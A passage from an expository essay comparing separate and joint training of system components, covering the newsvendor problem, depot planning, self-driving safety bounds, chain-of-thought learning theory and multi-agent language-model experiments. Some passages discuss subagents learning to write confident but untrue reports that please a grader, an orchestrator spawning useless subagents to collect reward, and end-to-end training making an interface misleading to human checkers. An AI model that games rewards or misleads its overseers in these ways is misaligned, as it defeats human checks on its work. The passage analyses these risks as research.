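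A small random nudge is enough to escape in that case, but other cases are harder. *Integrated Conditional Estimation-Optimization* (Qi, Grigas and Shen, 2021) studies systems that predict uncertain quantities and then optimize a decision under constraints. Small changes in the prediction often leave the decision unchanged until it jumps. A route planner, for example, keeps recommending the same road until the predicted delay passes some threshold. The final loss then has flat stretches where the gradient gives no direction, and poor solutions that gradient methods rarely leave. Qi and colleagues prove that their joint method approaches the best decision as data accumulates, if the model class contains the true model. To make training practical, they replace the jumping decision rule with a smooth approximation.

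### Limited data and imperfect models

Even a perfect search has to work with limited data. Economists and operations researchers often study this with the newsvendor problem. A shop orders *w* newspapers before it knows the demand *z*. Suppose each unsold copy costs it 5 and each copy it is short costs it 1:

$$c(w,z)=5\max(w-z,0)+\max(z-w,0)$$

One component estimates the distribution of demand by fitting the parameter *θ* of a family of distributions to past sales. The other computes the order *w*(*θ*) that would have the lowest average cost if that estimate were right.

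The engineers can choose *θ* in two ways. In estimate-then-optimize, they choose the *θ* that makes the past sales most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood, without considering how the estimate will be used. In integrated estimation-optimization, they choose the *θ* whose resulting order would have cost the least on the past sales. Both methods use the same interface and ordering component, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training signal for the estimate, which the driving studies do not do.

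Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare the methods by their regret, which is the extra average cost of a decision compared with the best decision *w*\*:

$$R(w)=\mathbb E[c(w,z)]-\mathbb E[c(w^*,z)]$$

Regret depends on which sales the shop happened to observe, so it is itself random. To compare two random regrets *X* and *Y*, the paper uses stochastic dominance. *Y* dominates *X* if

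$$P(X>x)\le P(Y>x)\quad\text{for every } x$$

so that *X* is no more likely than *Y* to exceed any given level. This is stronger than having a lower average.

The theorem shows that if the family of distributions contains the true one, then with enough data the regret of integrated training dominates that of separate training, so separate training is better. If the family does not contain the true distribution, the order reverses. Neither regret then has to shrink to zero, and the regret of integrated training approaches a level no higher than that of separate training.

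A simple case shows why. Suppose demand is normally distributed with variance 1 and the shop has to learn only the mean. With the costs above, demand has a one-in-six chance of falling below the best order. Separate training estimates the mean by averaging all *n* past sales, and the estimate has variance 1/*n*. Integrated training sets the order so that one sixth of past sales fall below it. By the standard formula for sample quantiles, this order has variance of about 2.2/*n*. Regret near the best order grows with the square of the error, so integrated training has about 2.2 times as much regret on average. It uses only whether each day's demand was above or below the order, not how far away it was. The general proof relies on the Cramér–Rao bound, which implies that maximum likelihood gives the most precise estimates in large samples when the model is right.

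Now suppose that demand has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most days are slow and a few are very busy, but the shop still assumes a normal distribution with variance 1. Separate training learns the correct mean but then orders about 0.03, at an average cost of 0.97. Integrated training learns the wrong mean but orders the best possible amount, about 0.18, at an average cost of 0.91. More data would not close this gap, because the error comes from the assumed shape of the distribution.

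Elmachtoub, Lam and their coauthors also include a method with no boundary, sample average approximation, which drops the demand model and picks whichever order would have cost least in the past. When the demand model is right, this method has the highest regret of the three or ties with integrated training, but its regret goes to zero when the model is wrong. In this setting, removing the boundary or training across it helps only if the component behind the boundary has a faulty model.

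The theorem requires independent samples from an unchanging distribution and an average loss that varies smoothly. The half that favours separate training also requires that the data determine the parameters uniquely, and that there be no more parameters than quantities to decide. That half does not apply to large neural networks, because many different settings of their parameters produce identical behaviour.

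In this result, the ranking flips as soon as the model is wrong by any amount. Two later papers address this awkward feature. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) studies finite samples. When the model is clearly wrong, the regret from integrated training approaches a lower level than the regret from separate training, and the remaining excess generally shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* rather than 1/√*n*. When the model is nearly right, separate training can still be better at avoiding very large regrets.

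*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's error with the noise in the data, which shrinks like 1/√*n*. When the model's error is much smaller than the noise, separate training has the lowest regret, followed by integrated training and then the method without a model. When the model's error is much larger, the order reverses. When the two are about equal, no ranking holds in general, because separate training suffers least from noise but most from the model's error, and the reverse is true of the method without a model. In newsvendor simulations of this middle case, integrated training did best.

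These results are relevant to Shah's prediction that well-integrated systems will perform best given enough data, computation and model size. If the model is fixed and faulty, more data reduces the noise but not the model's error, so it favours joint training. Larger models, however, can usually represent more distributions, which reduces the model's error and so favours separate training. The theorems don't show which effect is stronger when developers increase both data and model size.

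### Perfect predictions and bad decisions

*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) proves that training components separately can fail badly even if each one does its own job perfectly. In its example, a delivery company chooses where to put its depots. One component predicts each customer's demand and another predicts travel times. The cost of serving a customer is demand multiplied by travel time. When rain raises both, the average cost is higher than average demand multiplied by average travel time. If the components output only averages, the planner underestimates the cost of sites where rain slows traffic.

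The size of the loss has no upper limit. A version of their construction with round numbers has a planner choose between options A and B, *d* times over. For option A, a coin toss decides whether demand is 10 and travel time 0, or the other way round, so the cost is always 0. For option B, both are always 4, so the cost is 16. Two perfect predictors report averages of 5 and 5 for option A. The planner multiplies them to get 25, and picks B every time. End-to-end training leads the planner to pick A. If both systems also pay a fixed cost *C*, the ratio of their losses is

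$$\frac{C+16d}{C}$$

which grows without limit as the number of choices increases.

End-to-end training achieves this without widening the interface. In the proof, the predictor puts the average product of demand and travel time in the planner's demand input, and the number 1 in its travel-time input. The planner multiplies the two and gets the right cost. But a person who read the first number as a demand figure would be misled. If people were relying on that interface to check the system, end-to-end training would improve its decisions but make the check unreliable.

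Engineers could match end-to-end training here by separately training a component to predict the average product of demand and travel time, and labeling its output accurately. Cameron and colleagues effectively tested this in a simulation with 20 customers and 20 possible sites that varied the correlation between demand and travel time. As a benchmark, they chose the site using the average product for each customer-site pair in the training data. End-to-end training matched this benchmark at every correlation. The planner that used separate averages did much worse as the correlation became strongly positive. Its cost estimates were also wrong when the correlation was negative, but it still tended to pick the right site.

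They also prove that the gap is exactly zero when the cost depends linearly on the predictions, as a sum does, or when it is a product of quantities that are independent once the predictors' inputs are taken into account. For example, if rain is the only thing that connects demand and travel time, giving both predictors the weather report eliminates the gap.

End-to-end training can't repair every interface, however. Suppose two events always happen together or not at all, each with probability one half, and a planner receives only one probability for each event and treats them as independent. The best action has a small loss if both events happen or neither does, but a very large loss if only one does. If the probabilities leave both of the real cases possible, they also imply some chance that only one event happens, so the planner avoids this action. If they make one case certain, the planner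 picks another action that has a slightly smaller loss in that case but a large loss in the other. No pair of probabilities produces the right choice, however the predictor was trained. The interface needs another number, such as the probability that both events happen.

### Rare failures in driving

The argument for keeping boundaries looks stronger where failures must be extremely rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, make this argument about self-driving cars in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Suppose a car may fail at most once in a billion situations. If it fails twice as often, its engineers will have to watch 500 million situations on average to see one failure. Just checking an end-to-end system therefore takes on the order of 1/*ε* examples, where *ε* is the acceptable failure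 rate, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training it to take far more.

With separate modules, the engineers can multiply probabilities. A missed vehicle causes an accident only if the vehicle is also in a dangerous position. If vehicles in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than others, then

$$P(\text{missed and dangerous})\le P(\text{missed})\cdot P(\text{dangerous})$$

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua find the assumption reasonable, since dangerous vehicles are usually close and therefore easy to see. Adding a radar that detects vehicles independently of the camera multiplies in another small factor. They allow for some dependence by letting each conditional probability be up to *c* times the unconditional one. If three events each have probability one in a million and *c* is 1.1, the chance that all three occur together is at most

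$$1.1^3\times(10^{-6})^3\approx 1.3\times10^{-18}$$

By their formula, about 16 million examples without a failure are enough to establish the three separate rates with 95% confidence. Checking a rate of 10⁻¹⁸ directly would be impossible.

Nearly all of this saving depends on the near-independence, which is hard to verify. If one scene in a hundred million, perhaps one with an overturned truck of an unusual shape, makes all three events happen at once, the true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁸, which is billions of times the bound. A sample of 16 million examples would probably not include such a scene. To measure *c* directly, the engineers would need to observe the three events happening together, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

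The bound for the whole car also includes the probability that the car fails even though every module worked correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume this probability is close to zero, and give a sudden tire explosion as an example. But it also has to include failures caused by anything the interface leaves out, such as the ball that isn't on the list of object types. Their argument requires modules that engineers can check one by one, but it doesn't require training them separately. The same calculation could apply to a car whose modules were trained jointly but still produced checkable lists of vehicles.

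### Chains of reasoning

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and often write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers can train them on final answers alone or on the correct intermediate steps as well. Several recent theorems compare how much data the two approaches need as the chain of steps gets longer. In this work, "end-to-end" means training on final answers alone.

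*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem that the later papers build on. A fixed rule takes the text so far and adds one token, which in the simplest case is 0 or 1. After *T* repetitions, the last token is the answer. The learner knows a class of possible rules that contains the true one. The VC dimension of this class, *D*, measures its richness as the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The amount of data needed to learn a one-step rule grows in proportion to *D*.

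When a learner sees only final answers, the data it needs can grow in proportion to *D* × *T*. Joshi and colleagues construct classes for which a learner given fewer than *DT*/2 examples will, with probability at least 0.8, be wrong at least a quarter of the time. If *D* is 10 and the chain has 1,000 steps, *DT*/2 is 5,000 examples. When the learner also sees the steps, the data it needs grows at most in proportion to *D* × log *T*. Each chain then provides *T* worked examples of the same one-step rule, so the learner doesn't have to infer the rule from the final answer. This is a form of separate training, because each step has its own correct answer and the learner needs no signal from the final result.

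The contrast is weaker for finite classes. If the class contains |*F*| rules, either kind of training succeeds with a number of examples proportional to log |*F*|, however long the chain is. Any network stored in a computer belongs to a finite class. But for a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, log |*F*| is about 11 billion, so the guarantee may have little practical use.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, sharpened both results. They proved that when the steps are visible, the data needed does not depend on the length of the chain for any class of finite VC dimension, though the constant in their bound can be very large for some classes. When only the final answers are visible, the data needed can grow with chain length at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. Making the chain 100 times longer might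 require 100 times the data, 10 times, or no more. The amount of data that visible steps save therefore ranges from hardly any to an enormous amount.

Both papers assume that the rule is deterministic, but language models usually pick each token at random from a set of probabilities. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the theory to random rules, where the learner has to estimate the probability of the final token. Visible steps still never increase the data needed, since a learner can ignore them. But they give less information than under a deterministic rule, because each is only one random draw from the underlying probabilities. With random rules, learning a chain can take vastly more data than learning a single step to the same accuracy, even when all steps are visible.

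They also work out a specific case, in which a simple formula computes the next token's probability from the last *d* tokens. For chains of *d*² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, training with visible steps needs data proportional to *d*, while training on final answers needs data proportional to *d*². The difference in computation is even larger and appears for shorter chains. With visible steps, an efficient algorithm can learn to predict the final token for chains of any length. With final answers only, no efficient algorithm can do so for every chain length up to *d*, if a standard assumption from cryptography holds. The assumption is that no fast method can solve a puzzle in which someone secretly chooses some positions in a string of bits and reports, with occasional errors, whether the number of ones there is odd or even.

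The learner may not need labels for every step, either. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that moves from state to state according to an unknown rule. The learner can request a label showing the state at any point. The paper's algorithm splits long problems into short ones, learns those and combines the solutions. Labelling every step of a single *T*-step chain takes *T* labels, but the number the algorithm needs grows more slowly than any power of *T*.

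The same paper also studies learning from a checker that only confirms whether a guessed end state is correct. A model can start learning this way only if it sometimes guesses right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps about 35% of the time, but a hundred steps only about once in 38,000 attempts. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, with their method, the starting model needs to be good enough only on the short blocks. The result assumes that steps are deterministic and that the state contains everything relevant about the past.

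These theorems are hard to apply to systems of components for two reasons. First, they all assume that the same rule operates at every step, so one chain provides many examples of it. Joshi and colleagues note that if each step has its own rule, the data needed grows linearly with the number of steps, even when all the steps are visible. A car with different components for perception, prediction and planning looks more like that case. Second, the theorems assume that the visible steps come from the true rule. If people write down steps that are mistaken or needlessly clumsy, a model that learns from them can inherit the flaws, much as happened with the normal distribution in the newsvendor example.

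### Consequences for the cost claim

These results refute, as a general mathematical statement, the claim that internal boundaries always reduce performance. A separately trained demand model can lead to better orders than a jointly trained one, and visible reasoning steps can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Developers who are free to remove a boundary are also free to keep it, so if they always choose the best method available, requiring the boundary can't improve the result. But it can leave the result unchanged, so the claim is still false.

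Keeping an interface can still cause a loss, though. If the interface can't express what the planner needs, as with the two events that happen together, no amount of data or change in how the components learn will remove the loss. Only a better interface will, and some better interfaces may be harder for people to read. If the interface is adequate but the component has the wrong target, the loss disappears once engineers correct the target, as it did in the sender's case and the depot simulation. The theorems don't show how often engineers can find the right target in a system as complicated as a car. Many of them are existence proofs or worst-case results, so they show that large gains and losses are possible, but not that they are common.

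The theorems compare errors, regrets and amounts of data. Their definitions don't include goals or plans, so none of the theorems is about agency. In the newsvendor problem, the order has no effect on later demand, so even a perfectly trained system would gain nothing by trying to influence its customers. The reasoning chains have many steps, but the true rule fixes the correct answer from the start, and the learner gains nothing by changing the world in which it will be tested. A jointly trained system in these settings makes better predictions or decisions because its components fit together better. The theorems don't address whether joint training also produces goals when a system's actions affect what happens later.

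## Experiments on teams of language models

Teams of language models are a good test of the performance claim because experimenters can change only how the team learns and keep the text interface between the models the same. These experiments also go beyond the mathematical results on when joint training performs better, because a team that clicks through a website or searches a simulated house changes what it sees next.

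Gradients can't pass through the text, so joint training here means reinforcement learning from a shared result. Several of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model answers the same prompt several times and software scores each answer. If *K* answers earn rewards *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, with mean *R̄* and standard deviation *σ*, the credit for answer *c* is

$$A_c=\frac{R_c-\bar R}{\sigma}$$

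If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a credit of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6 each. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. The comparison is fair only if all the answers respond to the same prompt, which is harder to arrange in a team.

### Practice with a partner

*STRONGER-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a very large effect of joint training on a small puzzle. Two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, have up to four rounds to find a path from a start to a goal on a ten-by-ten grid with walls. One copy, the programmer, writes a Python program that prints a list of moves. The other, the planner, reads the program and its output and decides which moves to make.

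Before training, one copy working alone solves 5% of the grids and the pair solves 10%. When the two specialists train alone, they reach 11% and 14.5%, and they solve 16% when combined afterwards. When they train together, the pair reaches 96%. Swapping the two trained models, so that each does the other's job, lowers the success rate to 6%.

Joint training left the text interface as it was. No gradient passed between the models, and each specialist learned only from its own answers. The reward for model *i* had a shared part and a private part:

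$$r_i=\alpha\, r^{\text{team}}+r_i^{\text{local}}$$

with *α* set to 1. The shared part paid for getting closer to the goal. The planner's private part paid mostly for moves that lie on a shortest path, and the programmer's mostly for moves that do not lead away from the goal. Of the three changes that people call removing a boundary, only the move to a shared target applies here, and only in part, because the private rewards remained. Zhao and colleagues also matched the reward signals between the solo runs and the team runs. That leaves practice as the most obvious difference. In joint training the planner learned from programs that its partner had really written, and the programmer learned from rounds in which the planner had responded.

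The transcripts fit this explanation. The programmer learned to write standard search algorithms, and the planner to check the output and correct the final list of moves.

They also make the 16% look odd. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, finds a shortest path through any grid of this kind, and a model that can write it correctly hardly needs a partner. The programmer's 14.5% after training alone therefore suggests a failure of this training run rather than a limit of separate training. Engineers could, for instance, have shown the programmer some working search programs first. The experiment establishes that joint practice was a good way to train these two models, but not how much worse a well-designed separate method would do.

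Computing the private rewards requires knowing the shortest path, so these rewards might give the answer away. Zhao and colleagues checked this with the larger Qwen3-8B, with both roles sharing one network. When they rewarded the team only for solving the grid and each member for formatting its output correctly, success was 89%, against 93% with the detailed rewards. The detailed rewards helped a little, but most of the improvement over a single model did not depend on them.

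The best trained pairs also beat a single model trained by reinforcement learning, reaching 97% at the smaller size and 96% at the larger one, compared with 11% and 47% for the single model. If removing the boundary between planner and programmer always helped, we would expect the single model to win. However, the single model chose its moves directly, without running a search program, so part of the gap comes from the pairs' use of that tool.

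The gains are smaller in coding and mathematics. With Qwen3-8B, a trained pair in which one member writes code and the other writes tests scores 33.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while the trained single model scores 25.7%. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the scores are 56.6% for the pair and 54.8% for the single model. The pair also uses more computation per problem, because it has two models working over several rounds. Letting the single model revise its own answer over several rounds did not help in either field.

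### Sharing parameters and sharing a reward

Two roles can share one network and differ only in their prompts, or each role can have its own network. This choice is independent of whether the roles learn from a shared result. Experimenters often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

*Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides web tasks among three models. A planner sets the next subgoal, an actor turns it into a click or typed text, and a memory manager fetches notes from earlier successes. The test tasks use four real websites. Another model gives each complete attempt 1, 3 or 5 points, and every planning step in the attempt gets that score.

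Their preferred method trains only the planner and keeps the actor and the memory manager frozen. This isn't strictly separate training, because the planner learns from the whole team's final result and has to adapt to the actor it is given. Like the two models in the path puzzle, the planner practices with a real partner, but here only the planner adapts.

The comparison covers two alternatives. In one, only the actor learns. In the other, planner and actor train jointly and share one set of parameters. These are the success rates:

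| Site | Only the planner learns | Only the actor learns | Both learn, with shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 68.3% | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Google Maps | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Coursera | 38.1% | 31.0% | 42.9% |
| Allrecipes | 28.9% | 22.2% | 13.3% |

Training only the planner beats joint training on two sites, ties on one and loses on one. The percentages imply between 41 and 45 tasks per site, or 169 in all. By that count, the planner-only team completed 81 tasks and the jointly trained team 68. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The joint team's lead on Coursera is only two tasks.

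The main results table in the same paper gives higher figures for the planner-only team on two sites, 63.4% on Google Maps and 33.3% on Allrecipes. This is probably because the comparison above left out "continuous memory", a store of past attempts in the form of vectors; its planner-only column matches a run without that memory. Memory doesn't explain a discrepancy on Coursera, where the figure with continuous memory is 45.2% in the paper's test of memory but 38.1% in the main table. That discrepancy is larger than the Coursera gap between planner-only and joint training, so the result for any single site is weak evidence.

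Wu and colleagues attribute the weak result of joint training to the shared parameters. One network had to learn both broad plans and precise clicks at once, which they think confused the two roles. They write that separate parameters with alternating updates might avoid the problem but would take roughly twice the resources to train. They tested joint training only with shared parameters, so the weak result may be due more to the sharing than to joint training. The pair in the path puzzle kept separate parameters and gained a great deal from training together.

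In another experiment, sharing parameters helped. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to plan a whole task, carry out the plan step by step and revise it as results come in. The model first learns to follow plans written by a stronger model, then learns to write good plans itself, and finally practises both together, with a reward for proper formatting and the final outcome. The tasks include household chores in a text simulation, crafting recipes, word guessing and mazes.

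Their comparison of a "unified" with an "isolated" design puts planner and executor in one network or in two. The two-network version goes through the first two stages only, one for each network, so the unified design differs from it both in sharing parameters and in having the joint stage. Another of their experiments, tucked away in an appendix, helps to separate these. It trains one shared network on the first two stages and leaves out the joint one. The average scores over six tasks are:

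| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overall plan, reward for format and outcome | 63.59 | 63.33 | 67.00 |
| Two networks, no joint stage | 64.36 | 65.51 | 67.11 |
| One network, no joint stage | 66.04 | 67.94 | 69.44 |
| One network, joint stage last | 68.53 | 70.43 | 69.77 |
| One network, all three stages' rewards at once | 65.80 | 67.21 | 68.79 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the unified design leads the isolated one by 4.17 points, of which 1.68 come from putting both roles in one network and 2.49 from joint training. With Llama 3.1-8B, the two contribute 2.43 and 2.49 points respectively. With Qwen3-8B, joint training adds only 0.33 of the 2.66 points. Joint training therefore accounts for about an eighth to three fifths of the advantage, depending on the model.

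Even this split is imperfect. Each of the two networks trained for two passes through the data, while the shared network trained for four, so the shared network had more practice in total. The first two stages also included a reward for completing the task, so the isolated components were not trained purely on targets of their own. Lu and colleagues also used one model, DeepSeek-V3, to simulate the environment, assign the rewards and grade the final tests. A system trained longer on those rewards may partly have learned to produce what DeepSeek-V3 scores highly.

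The last row of the table is the most surprising. The model did worse when it trained on all the rewards from the start than when it skipped the joint stage. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model that can't yet follow a plan gets conflicting signals about how to write one. If so, separate training can be useful preparation for joint training, and developers don't have to choose between them.

In their training curves for Llama 3.1-8B, the judge's rating of the written plans dropped slightly at the start of the joint stage, while success on the whole task kept rising. Plan ratings recovered later. Lu and colleagues think the planner was adjusting its plans to what the executor could do. So for a short time, training on the final outcome produced plans that worked better but looked worse to a reader. This is a mild form of the problem in the depot example, where the planner's inputs no longer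 matched their labels. In the path puzzle, this could hardly have happened to the program itself, because a Python interpreter had to run it.

Zhao and colleagues made the opposite comparison, training both teams jointly and varying only whether the roles shared parameters. With the smaller model, separate networks did better on all three programming tests, by between 1 and 3.1 points. On olympiad mathematics, one shared network did better, scoring 39.6% against 35.2%. Their explanation is that writing code and writing tests are quite different skills, whereas both members of the mathematics team have to reason about the same problem. On the path puzzle, the two versions scored almost the same, at 96% and 97%, so any benefit from joint training there did not depend on merging the two roles into one network.

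### Credit for a turn, a plan or an action

Joint training can also fail because it assigns credit wrongly. In a team, the second-round prompt contains everything that happened in the first round, so two attempts at the same problem soon lead to different prompts. Ordinary GRPO then compares answers to different prompts. A planner looks more or less skilled depending on how good its partner is.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this by having each model write four candidate answers to the same prompt at every turn. Software scores the answers, and the team continues from the best one. The method therefore compares a programmer's answer only with the same programmer's other answers to that prompt. With Qwen3-8B on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the method raised success from 30% under ordinary GRPO to 96% with a shared network and 98% with separate ones. On a set of contest programming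 problems, ordinary GRPO lowered the team's success from 17.6% before training to 10.3%, while the corrected method gave 18.1%. All these teams trained jointly on a shared reward, so a developer who had tried only ordinary GRPO on programming would have concluded that joint training does harm.

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to assign credit between levels of a task. At every step, a single network writes whether to keep or change its current subgoal, what the subgoal is, and which action to take. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the subgoal "find a cup" may last for several actions before the model moves on to cleaning it.

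Credit for a subgoal depends on what the model achieved while pursuing it. A critic predicts the future reward *V*(*s*) at each state *s* where the model picks a new subgoal. If subgoal *k* begins in state *sₖ* and ends in state *sₖ₊₁*, its immediate credit is

$$\delta_k=\tilde r_k+\tilde\gamma_k V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)$$

where *r̃ₖ* is the reward collected along the way and *γ̃ₖ* discounts for the time it took. A second prediction, which takes the current subgoal as given, provides the baseline for single actions. For instance, say the critic expects a reward of 0.5 at the start, and 0.6 once the model has chosen "find a cup". The model opens an empty drawer, and the estimate falls to 0.55. It then opens a cupboard and finds a cup, which ends the subgoal at an estimate of 0.7. Ignoring discounting, the subgoal earns +0.2, the drawer −0.05 and the cupboard +0.15. The full method adds some credit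 from later steps as well, but an action's own sum stops where its subgoal ends. Anything beyond that point reaches it only through the critic's estimate.

This amounts to putting a boundary into the training signal of a single network. Peng and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, gave a success rate of 68.2%. The rate was 81.3% when the model had to write out its subgoals but PPO still assigned credit in the usual way, and 95.3% when subgoals and actions received separate credit.

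The first step added only a handover in text, so its results show the effect of that change alone. For two of the three existing methods, a model with an explicit division between planning and acting learned better than one without. One of these, a stronger method than GRPO that compares attempts passing through the same state, went from 86.7% to 91.1%. GRPO itself went from 71.1% to 69.8%, a difference well within the noise. Before training, the new format lowered success from 8.3% to 2.9%, probably because such a small model had trouble following it.

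The experiment shows that one final reward can improve a plan and its execution at the same time, but does so much more reliably if the training method takes account of the boundary between them. The experiment never trains the planner and executor separately, so it doesn't test whether joint training beats separate training. Peng and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions such as perfect critics, that their estimate of an action's credit is never noisier than the ordinary one.

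### Frozen subagents

The models in these experiments have at most eight billion parameters. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which it uses for each token. The model can act as an orchestrator, which divides a task and delegates the pieces to subagents that work in parallel. For example, it can divide a request to find a fact about each of a hundred companies among many subagents.

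To teach this ability, the Kimi Team trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of the model from earlier in training. The training method treats their reports, like web pages, as something the orchestrator observed. The team started with small subagents to save computation and moved to larger ones later.

The report gives two reasons for not training everything together. Credit is ambiguous, since a right or wrong final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did, and such training is unstable.

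A made-up case shows how bad the first problem can get. Five subagents each return a correct report 80% of the time, and the final answer is right only if all five reports are. The team then succeeds in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its attempts. Even when one subagent's report is correct, the attempt fails 59% of the time because at least one of the other four is wrong. A correct report still earns a higher average reward than a wrong one, 0.41 against 0, so learning is possible. But it takes many attempts to average out the noise, which grows with the number of subagents.

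The orchestrator's own reward has three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last part of the reward is for the quality of the final result. The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tends to revert to doing everything itself. With that part alone, the orchestrator could earn reward by creating many subagents with nothing sensible to do, so the middle part rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The developers reduce both *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero over the course of training, which leaves only the reward for the final result.

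They also limit the time a team may take, measured in what they call critical steps:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_t\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

Here *S* is the number of steps that the orchestrator or a given subagent takes in stage *t*. If the orchestrator takes one step and its three subagents take 5, 8 and 20, the stage counts as 21 critical steps, although the team took 34 in total. Splitting the longest job would reduce that number, but adding more short jobs would not.

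The published results compare this team with a single copy of the model. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many pieces of information, the single model scored 72.7% and the team 79.0%, and the team was up to 4.5 times as fast on such searches. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the single model scored 60.6% and the team 78.4%. The single model reached 74.9% when it could clear out its context, the text it has to keep in view, so most of that gap seems to come from the context filling up. These comparisons support using a team, but they can't show that freezing the subagents was better than training them, because they don't include a jointly trained team with the same orchestrator and tasks.

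The Kimi Team doesn't object to joint training in general. It trained the part of the model that reads images together with the language model, on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. When it later applied reinforcement learning to visual tasks, scores on text-only tests also rose, for instance from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. This is a small piece of evidence for Shah's suspicion that links between distant skills are denser than they look.

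### Grading the reports

Freezing the subagents is one way to handle ambiguous credit. Another would be to let them learn and grade each one on the report it hands over. A report is an interface, written as a separate piece of text, so someone can grade it without knowing how the whole attempt turned out and can credit a good report even if the attempt failed. It would be harder to separate the contributions in a single long stream of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues do something similar with their programming team. The member that writes tests earns part of its reward when a program known to be correct passes them, regardless of what its partner's code does.

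HiPER's subgoals and the turn-by-turn comparisons also use a division inside the system to assign credit, and both raised success on most of the tests. Developers who want a readable interface for safety and those who want efficient training may therefore sometimes want the same thing.

A subagent that earns credit for the quality of its reports learns to write reports that its grader scores highly. If the grader rewards confident prose with many citations, the subagent may learn to supply those whether or not the content is true. The reports then stay readable but become less useful as a check.

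### Model strength, and what the scores leave out

Shah expected integrated systems to gain an advantage as computation, data and models grow. These experiments cover too narrow a range to test this, but they hint that training a team's models helps less when those models are larger or newer. On the path puzzle, training together took the small pair from 10% to 97%, and the larger pair, which already cooperated fairly well without it, from 71% to 96%. In PilotRL, the joint stage added about 2.5 points for two older models and almost nothing for Qwen3-8B. Wu and colleagues found that training the planner raised their average over nine sets of web tasks from 27.4% to 35.1% with one model, but only from 35.2% to 35.8% with a newer one.

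In Sokoban, joint training raised the larger pair's success rate from 16% to 98%, but the small pair's only from 0% to at most 11.5%. This is evidence against the idea that stronger models need less joint training. The small pair probably never solved enough puzzles to learn from its successes. Joint training may help most when a team already succeeds sometimes but still has much room to improve. That is a guess from a handful of models and tasks, and most of the tasks are puzzles or simulations that software can check.

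These experiments provide only limited evidence about the agency claim. The teams were agentic before training. An untrained pair facing a grid already tries some moves, looks at the result and revises its plan. Training made the pairs much better at this, but success rates, plan ratings and numbers of turns don't show whether the members of a team have come to share a goal.

The role swap in the path puzzle comes closest to examining the inside of a team. Success fell to 6%, so the two models had learned different things and neither could replace the other. Joint training therefore didn't turn them into copies of one general problem solver. The team could still be a unified agent, because specialists can serve a common goal. The planner may have learned something like a goal of getting to the goal square, and to use its partner for that purpose. Or it may have learned a set of habits for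 checking this partner's programs that happen to lead to the goal square. Either would produce the same 96% success rate on grids like those in training.

An orchestrator rewarded for creating subagents, like Kimi K2.5's, could create useless ones to increase that part of its reward at the expense of the task. The developers anticipated this and added a reward term to prevent it. Such a goal, if that is the right word, would belong to the orchestrator and conflict with the purpose of the whole system. This suggests that rewarding a team's result does not guarantee that every part will serve that result.

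Freezing the subagents may not prevent unified agency. The team's reward then shapes only the orchestrator, but the subagents still do what it asks. If the orchestrator acquired a goal of its own during training, the subagents would work toward that goal without having learned it, much like the executor that Wei Dai imagined connecting to a planner.

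## Experiments on recognition, translation and game playing

Teams of language models can already act toward a result before they train together, so experiments on them don't show whether removing an internal boundary creates agency. Image recognition and speech translation are better suited to that question because neither task requires a system to act over several steps, and researchers can keep the task the same while they remove a boundary. Game-playing programs provide a contrast because they were already agentic before their developers removed some of their internal boundaries.

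### Local targets inside one network

Researchers can test the performance claim cleanly by using stop-gradients to divide an image-recognition network into blocks. The layers, the images and the width of the channel between blocks stay the same, and only the training signal changes.

An early block that no longer receives the final error needs another target. In local learning, researchers attach a small extra network, the auxiliary head, to each block except the last. The head learns to guess the image's label from that block's output. Call block *k* *F*ₖ, its output *h*ₖ, its head *g*ₖ and the correct label *y*. Then

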